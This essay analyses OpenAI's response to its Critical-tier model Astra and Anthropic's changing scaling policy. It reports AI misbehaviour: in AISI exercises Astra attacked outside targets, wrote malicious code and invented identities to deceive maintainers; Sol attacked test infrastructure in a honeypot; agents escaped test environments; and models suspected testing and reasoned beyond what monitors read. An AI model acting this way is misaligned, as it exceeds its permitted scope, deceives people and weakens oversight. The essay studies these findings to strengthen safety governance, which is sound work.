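The two-week pause, which drew the most attention, was mainly a response to the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part. A spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2026) said that "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and that the company then took extra time to make the launch safe. The pause is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI does when it reaches a tier without a standard. What happened to Astra's own workloads after 7 August is better evidence.

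On that date OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. It required isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of the weights. Work that met the requirements could continue. By 18 August some training and evaluation met them, but a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

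The largest run was training future versions of Astra, not the version that OpenAI released in September. OpenAI paused this run while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and collect evidence of alignment. It restarted the largest run 21 days after the first warning and four days before announcing that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The company also reported that these measures required substantial engineering work and delayed research. Experts cited in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) put the computing cost of investigating the break-in alone at between $4 million and $15 million.

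OpenAI publicly committed itself to releasing the model before it had judged whether the safeguards were good enough. On 10 August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company was pausing parts of its work on the model but would eventually release it. OpenAI left the date open, so this commitment doesn't show that the later review was a formality.

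### The evidence for releasing it

OpenAI's case for release covered two dangers. Malicious users might attack well-protected systems with Astra, or Astra might take harmful actions nobody had authorised. For each danger, OpenAI announced how Astra compared with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. Part of the gap comes from the test's design. AI attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so a low score for Sol was expected. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of the training data, to check that Astra had not simply learned to resist familiar attackers.

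The test examined the model alone, without the classifiers that also screen users' requests and the model's answers. So not all of the 8.5% of prompts that got past Astra's refusals would succeed in ordinary use. OpenAI also attacked the complete system, and its automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the system to help develop exploits. The company added fixes and kept testing them. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

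OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions with a honeypot, which tempts a model to do something it should not. Testers gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks, in which success meant capturing a hidden flag. They planted a second flag in the systems that ran the test, which a model could get by attacking a part of those systems it had no permission to attack. Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Astra solved 1.3% of the tasks honestly.

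That is encouraging, especially as OpenAI had not trained Astra on honeypots of this kind, but the test covered only two planted services. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded its warnings about the limits of such results. It acknowledged that having no failures in one test does not establish that the model will respect every boundary elsewhere.

AISI found such a failure when it gave Astra difficult cyber exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented identities to deceive their maintainers. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, the figure fell to 2 in 500. Everything was simulated, and Astra often suspected this, so AISI could not tell how Astra would behave with real targets.

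The two results are compatible. Astra left the test's own infrastructure alone but sometimes attacked outsiders when the limits of its task were unclear. A safeguards argument that relied only on the honeypot would not have accounted for these attacks.

Astra's references to possibly being tested also weaken the favourable results. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had three days to test a nearly finished version. At the highest reasoning setting, about half of the samples included a statement that the model might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

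OpenAI also uses monitoring as a safeguard, but much of it depends on reading the model's written reasoning, and Astra can do more than Sol without writing its reasoning down. AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor and said that it relies mainly on the model's alignment, with monitoring as a backup. This makes it more important to know whether Astra behaves well only when it suspects a test.

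Overall, the evidence supports OpenAI's claim that Astra behaves better than Sol. In simulations of 54,218 internal coding tasks, for example, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But Sol was a High model, and behaving better than a less capable model does not show that Astra's remaining risk is acceptable.

### Whether OpenAI kept its rule

The answer depends partly on when the rule applied. Read narrowly, it applied once a model had reached Critical. OpenAI announced on 1 September that this had happened and said in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient, so on this reading the required halt lasted no time. Such a rule protects nobody during the weeks when the developer is trying to find out how dangerous the model is.

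OpenAI did not rely on the narrow reading. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework also calls for extra safeguards during development when the company forecasts that a model will reach Critical. However, if the rule applied from 7 August, slowing development differs from the "halt" in OpenAI's own wording.

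OpenAI's best defence is that the rule required a halt only until the company had specified a standard. It had security requirements on 7 August and paused the Astra work that did not meet them. If those requirements were the Critical standard, the rule no longer required a halt to work that met them.

This defence is only partly convincing. The requirements of 7 August dealt mainly with security and monitoring, while the argument for release also needed standards for jailbreak resistance and alignment. OpenAI says it kept the larger runs on hold while it "established higher bars" for their training environment. It was therefore still writing some of the requirements in late August, when smaller-scale training was under way. OpenAI observed the halt for its largest run, but for the rest of Astra's development it replaced the halt with a rule that secure work could continue.

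That replacement may well have been better than a complete stop. Some of the smaller runs produced the evidence OpenAI needed, and continued training in a properly isolated environment may carry little risk. But the company made the change after the warning and never publicly explained how "halt further development" had come to permit training.

Critics in the press mostly questioned whether the slowdown was enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* pointed out that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, and doubted that the rule would survive commercial pressure. Forlini thought the new protections were hard to judge until OpenAI published a full technical account of the break-in. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of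 agent monitoring". These critics commented in August, so they could not assess the evidence OpenAI gave for the release.

Anthropic drew a different conclusion about its own models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company believes its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Axios also observed that both companies were slowing some releases but "neither is stopping".

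OpenAI says it took the time it needed. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, told reporters that as models become more capable, OpenAI wants to be extremely confident that it can measure their abilities and that they meet rising standards of alignment. The company deserves credit for announcing its doubt within a day and holding back an expensive run, but outsiders still cannot tell when the framework's condition for resuming work was met.

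### When OpenAI wrote the Critical standard

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any model reached the Critical level. The framework's appendix of possible safeguards covered only the High level. When Astra arrived sixteen months later, OpenAI had not made that update.

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and deployment. Axios said the company was rewriting a document that mostly dated from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra under the old version and its "sufficiently minimize" requirement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised this requirement as vague for High models, and the old version explained it in even less detail for the Critical level.

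On 28 September, after the release, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework for safety documentation during training. *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November, eleven weeks after the release. It describes containment during research, alignment tests and monitoring for internal use, and protections for external use. It is the closest to a general standard of anything OpenAI has published since Astra, but it came too late to be used for Astra. By early December, the company did not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework or a separate Critical standard.

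OpenAI may have had a more precise internal standard. The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on a confidential safeguards report, and the company's leadership then decided that the protections were sufficient. That report may contain the pass marks that OpenAI has to choose for each safeguard. But everyone who set or applied the standard answered to the company, and the leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms.

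OpenAI set at least some of the criteria after it had built the model. It designed the honeypot test following the July incident. After Astra had finished training, it built another test, which checks whether a model accepts a refusal from an automated reviewer. In its public announcement, the company compared Astra's results with Sol's and gave no pass mark for either test.

If a test is written after training, nobody can have trained the model on it, but it is a problem to decide that late what counts as passing. A developer can avoid this by agreeing on the pass mark and the kind of test before training, then having someone write the tasks afterwards. OpenAI could have done this for jailbreaks and unauthorised actions in 2025, when it already knew that both would matter for a Critical model.

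### A model fallback clause

The following clause combines a halt with a referral. It allows restricted access, but only as a decision that somebody has to justify.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer cannot rule out that a model has reached a tier with no approved safeguards standard, or no prepared argument is valid for the model. The developer or any reviewer may declare this. |
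| Default action | Within 24 hours, the developer stops training the model and its successors, and stops staff and customers from using it. Only tests and work on safeguards may continue, under a holding argument that reviewers approved before training. |
| Decision-maker | A panel, named before training, whose members gain nothing from a release. The developer may tighten the restrictions, but only the panel may loosen them. |
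| Time limit | Two weeks for each of four steps: the developer proposes a standard, the panel accepts or changes it, testers run the tests, and the panel decides. If anyone misses a deadline, the restrictions stay. |
| Exit condition | The model meets pass marks that the panel fixed before the tests, and the panel accepts a written argument that this is enough. Training, internal use, limited access and public release each need a separate decision. |

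The deadlines limit how long decision-makers can take, but the halt itself has no time limit. If the restrictions expired after eight weeks, a developer could regain use of its model by waiting.

The clause would have taken effect for Astra on 7 August, because it uses the same "cannot rule out" condition that OpenAI used. Benchmarking could have continued in isolated environments, along with the small runs needed to check safeguards. Ordinary training would have stopped, even on secure systems. The largest run would have stopped too, because it was producing Astra's successors.

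OpenAI would have had until 21 August to propose a standard, and the panel until 4 September to accept or change it. The tests would have ended by 18 September and the panel would have decided by 2 October, 29 days after the actual release. If each step had taken one week, the decision would have come on 4 September, a day after the release.

A standard agreed before training would have removed the first two steps. Testing and the final decision, at two weeks each, would also have ended on 4 September. Most of the delay that the clause adds therefore comes from not having written the standard earlier.

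The panel's choice of pass marks could have changed the result. Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak prompts, with a 95% interval from 88.4% to 94.4%. It would have passed if the panel had required a score of 90%, but failed if the panel had required the whole interval to be above 90%. Either requirement is defensible, but a company choosing between them after seeing the score would know which one let it release the model.

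The same is true of AISI's exercise. With a 1% limit on attacks outside the task, Astra would have passed the version that ruled out internet access, at 0.4%, and failed the version that left the matter open, at 12%. The panel would have had to decide beforehand whether real users reliably state such restrictions clearly. They often don't, so the version that left the matter open seems the better test.

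Failing a mark would not have required OpenAI to abandon Astra. The company could have retrained the model, improved its monitoring, or asked for limited access only. Limited access matters because delay can also reduce safety. During testing, Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software, which OpenAI reported to the software's maintainers. Under the clause, the panel could have let selected defenders use Astra to find such flaws while the public release was on hold, if it was satisfied that their accounts were secure and that Astra would stay within its task.

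A panel with no stake in a release loses nothing from delay, so it might be too cautious or slow. The developer could name a second panel in advance to hear the case if the first misses a deadline. The developer should not be able to take back the decision, since the clause is meant partly to guard against its impatience.

A severe fallback also gives a company a reason to avoid finding out that it applies. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra promptly, but another developer could postpone a difficult test until after release or describe a worrying result as preliminary. The clause therefore lets any reviewer declare that the trigger has been met. This helps only if reviewers receive the test results when the developer does and can see which planned tests remain.

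## Choosing between prepared arguments and one written afterwards

The fallback clause would have delayed GPT-6 Astra by about a month, mostly because OpenAI had no standard ready. That is a reason to write as much as possible before training. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, but since 2024 it has gradually moved towards writing its argument once it has a model to describe.

### How Anthropic's policy changed

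Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied levels of capability to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above "largely undefined", because the models that would need them were several generations away. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

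Anthropic also set many details of its testing in advance, including particular evaluations and a sixfold buffer for future scaling. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that its latest tests had been three days late and that some had left out basic elicitation techniques. Staff had also replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with better ones, although the policy arguably required Anthropic to amend the policy text first.

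A rule that discourages staff from improving a test is bad, but the missing elicitation was a weakness, and a fixed requirement made it easier to notice. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced the fixed evaluations with a requirement that staff argue, using the best tests available at the time, that a model was far enough from each threshold. In March 2025 the company also dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one.

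Version 3.0, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic now separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models, the ways they could cause a catastrophe and the protections in place, and assesses how much risk remains.

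The industry recommendations in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still resemble a set of prepared branches. For each capability threshold, they describe what a developer should be able to argue but leave the choice of safeguards mostly open. For example, if a model could plausibly sabotage important work, its developer should argue that it will not do so in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. At first this argument may rely heavily on what the model cannot do. As that becomes harder to show, the developer should add monitoring, restrictions and evidence about the model's behaviour. A branching safety case prepares for the same move from inability to safeguards, but Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to make this change.

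### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Whatever its competitors do, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons, publish its risk reports and maintain the roadmap. But its promises to delay a model depend on what other companies do.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
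| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes |
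| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, at a cost Anthropic could match | Make a significant effort to do as well | Not necessarily |

"Highly capable" means that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The table doesn't cover a close race in which at least one company cannot show that its model is safe, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic may still pause in that case, as it made clear in version 3.1, but it has not promised to.

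Outside review is also conditional. Anthropic must arrange one if a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. Since April, the trust that appoints some of the company's directors has also been able to request a review in other cases. Anthropic's decision in November that it had met the research threshold may not trigger a review by itself, because that decision was about future models and the rule applies to reports covering a model that has crossed the threshold.

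### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. Models had entered the zone of ambiguity, where tests could not show whether they were safe or dangerous. Governments had acted slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The company also might be unable to build the higher safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

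Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily, but decided that this would defeat the purpose. It also argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. It conceded that this had not yet happened.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, is more critical of binding promises in general. A promise makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later, unless the company predicted the future badly, in which case it makes the right thing harder to do. He thinks Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights may have drawn effort away from ordinary security improvements that would have helped against many more threats. Staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may also try to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

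Karnofsky wants goals that are ambitious but achievable, more like a runner's personal record than a world record. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic set a roadmap goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with the results of bounties it had run since April.

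This was a useful goal partly because Anthropic had set the standard of comparison in advance, but the company judged its own success. Another early goal, which it had met by the start of April, was to launch some ambitious security research projects. Launching a project is much easier than getting a result from it, so the number of goals a company meets is a poor measure of how much safer it has become.

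### Did Anthropic drop the promise as it began to bind?

Before 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Critics complain that it gave up the commitment just as keeping it was about to become expensive.

The dates give the complaint some support. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was getting harder to rule out. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from misalignment to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and no longer required the argument. Karnofsky also reports that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the most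 demanding thresholds within two years.

Anthropic had made a smaller change in May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3. It narrowed the security standard so that its protections no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. The company explained that the danger came from large numbers of people using a jailbroken model, and that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect it. That argument is reasonable, but outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic would have found it equally persuasive a year earlier.

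Karnofsky replies that he had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, and that waiting until the last moment would have looked worse. Anthropic had also started writing reports on sabotage risk for its new models, including Opus 4.6, without waiting for them to cross the threshold. The old commitment was never absolute either, since the policy contained an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but from the second version of the policy onwards, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones.

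The critics seem right about the timing. Anthropic changed the rule when it could see that the rule would soon be burdensome to follow, which is when a commitment is supposed to help. It is less clear how much protection anyone lost, because the promise gave Anthropic a way out and nobody had defined the safeguards it would have required.

Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI but giving their own views, disliked the rewrite at first and later became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer something else. They prefer the third, and value the risk reports because these also cover models used only inside the company. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model whose risks are unacceptable. They think a report that admits high risk while defending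 a release will not cause the alarm that a pause would have. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without adding any transparency.

Anthropic could also have made a smaller promise. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have committed to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or to board approval for models above a certain level. It could also have promised a short delay, like the one it chose in November 2026, when it postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. According to a passage StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the company had recently decided to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also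 paused general releases of new advanced models.

This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can be cautious without having bound itself. It also suggests that the old promise was unrealistic mainly because a pause could have lasted for years. Six weeks is not much shorter than the eight weeks the fallback clause would need if everyone met the deadlines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still considers pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants laws that would slow it down. However, Anthropic chose the standard for this delay shortly before applying it. Its unconditional promises did not require the delay, and the company could decide differently next time.

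### A safety case that grows with the system

Both approaches treat the argument as something a developer writes at one time, which Feakins and colleagues think is a mistake. In established safety engineering, people start the safety case when they start designing the system and revise it until the system goes out of use.

Feakins and colleagues give an example in which a model acquires weapons knowledge from its pretraining data. The developer cannot remove all of this knowledge because there is too much text, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This works imperfectly, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Whoever is responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept what remains of it, along with side effects such as a greater tendency to flatter users.

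A developer that records each decision when it happens gives reviewers a chance to object while the design can still change. A risk report can describe the same decisions, but only after training is over. A branching safety case could miss them if branches are selected by test scores alone. Two models with the same scores could need different arguments if one developer filtered its training data and the other relied on refusals.

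This method also needs a limit on acceptable risk. Feakins and colleagues suggest a British principle under which a company must reduce risk until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. They offer this as a way around the problem that even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the possible loss infinite. The principle does not seem to help, since no cost is disproportionate to an infinite loss. The developer would have to keep adding safeguards forever or choose a stopping point. If staff revise the case throughout development, they have many opportunities to move that point.

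### The three approaches compared

| | Branches agreed before training | Risk report on existing models | Case developed with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the actual model | Poor until testers add the results, and a misfit has no argument at all | Good for the models it covers | Good, if staff keep it up to date |
| Time to review | Months, while nobody has a finished model to release | Reviewers may finish after the company has moved on | The whole project, but reviewers must follow every revision |
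| Resistance to motivated reasoning | Good if the limits are precise and the company can afford to obey them | Poor, because the company sees the results before deciding what they mean | Depends on who can change the limits |
| What an outsider can check | Whether the company followed its own rule | The reasoning and evidence, apart from redactions | How the design and the argument changed, if the company shares the drafts |

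A report on an existing model can include events that nobody predicted. In August 2026 Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" after security incidents involving its models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). The same report covered a more capable model that the company had not released. An argument prepared the previous year could not have included the incidents or the unreleased model.

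The review took much longer. The report's section on automated research covered the models as of 15 July, and METR published its review of that section 113 days later, on 5 November. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated four days after that. If METR had found the risk unacceptable, the company would already have been using the models for months.

Anthropic's rules allow this order. Anthropic must send a report to any required outside reviewer within a week of giving it to its board, and it asks for public comments within 30 days. The company hopes that eventually reviewers will finish before the board considers the report, but doesn't require this.

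Motivated reasoning is a danger in all three approaches. Karnofsky found that a threshold with burdensome consequences pressured staff to conclude that models were below it, and he expects people to be more honest in a report that has no pass mark. He may well be right about how the report describes the risk, but without a pass mark, the company can describe a serious risk honestly and then persuade itself that the benefits justify it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make that judgement. The board and the trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the danger anyway.

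Prepared rules are the easiest for outsiders to check, although what they can check may be trivial. Anyone can understand that a test was three days late, but judging whether a long report's reasoning is sound takes expertise and access to the redacted parts. Anthropic has made some of this easier by promising to disclose each redaction and to show the complete report to at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version misled people. Before July, it had promised to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance.

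### What to fix and what to leave open

For each part of an argument, a developer can ask whether the finished model's results would be a good reason to change it, and whether the developer would benefit from the change. If the results are irrelevant and the developer would benefit, the developer should settle that part before training and let only its reviewers loosen it. If the part depends on the results, the developer has to wait for them before writing it. Many parts are in between, and for those the developer should write an early version and record every revision, as Feakins and colleagues recommend.

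| Part of the argument | When to settle it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk is acceptable | Before training | The answer does not depend on how capable the model turns out to be |
| What a developer must show at each tier | Before training, even for distant tiers | Anthropic could write this down without knowing which safeguards would work |
| Safeguards for the next tier | Before training, in detail | This worked for ASL-3 |
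| Safeguards for later tiers | In outline, with more detail as they get closer | Anthropic could not specify ASL-4 several generations ahead |
| Tests and pass marks | Before training, with reviewers' approval for replacements | Staff need to be able to improve a test without lowering the standard |
| What happens if no argument works | Before training | A company that already has a model to sell will prefer a mild rule |
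| Why this particular model is safe | After testing | Only the results can support it |

If a model has no safety argument, the default response has to be something the company would really do. Anthropic's experience suggests that a delay of several weeks is realistic, while a promise to stop for years may only encourage the company to rewrite its policy.

Much of what now appears in risk reports could be written earlier. One of the eight claims in the misalignment argument of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, the training process it used, and an assessment of the models' alignment. It could have written the first two parts and shown them to reviewers before training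 began, and drafted the third from its training plan. Only the alignment assessment had to wait for the finished models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, so reviewers would also need to agree beforehand on how large a jump would make the experience with earlier models unreliable.
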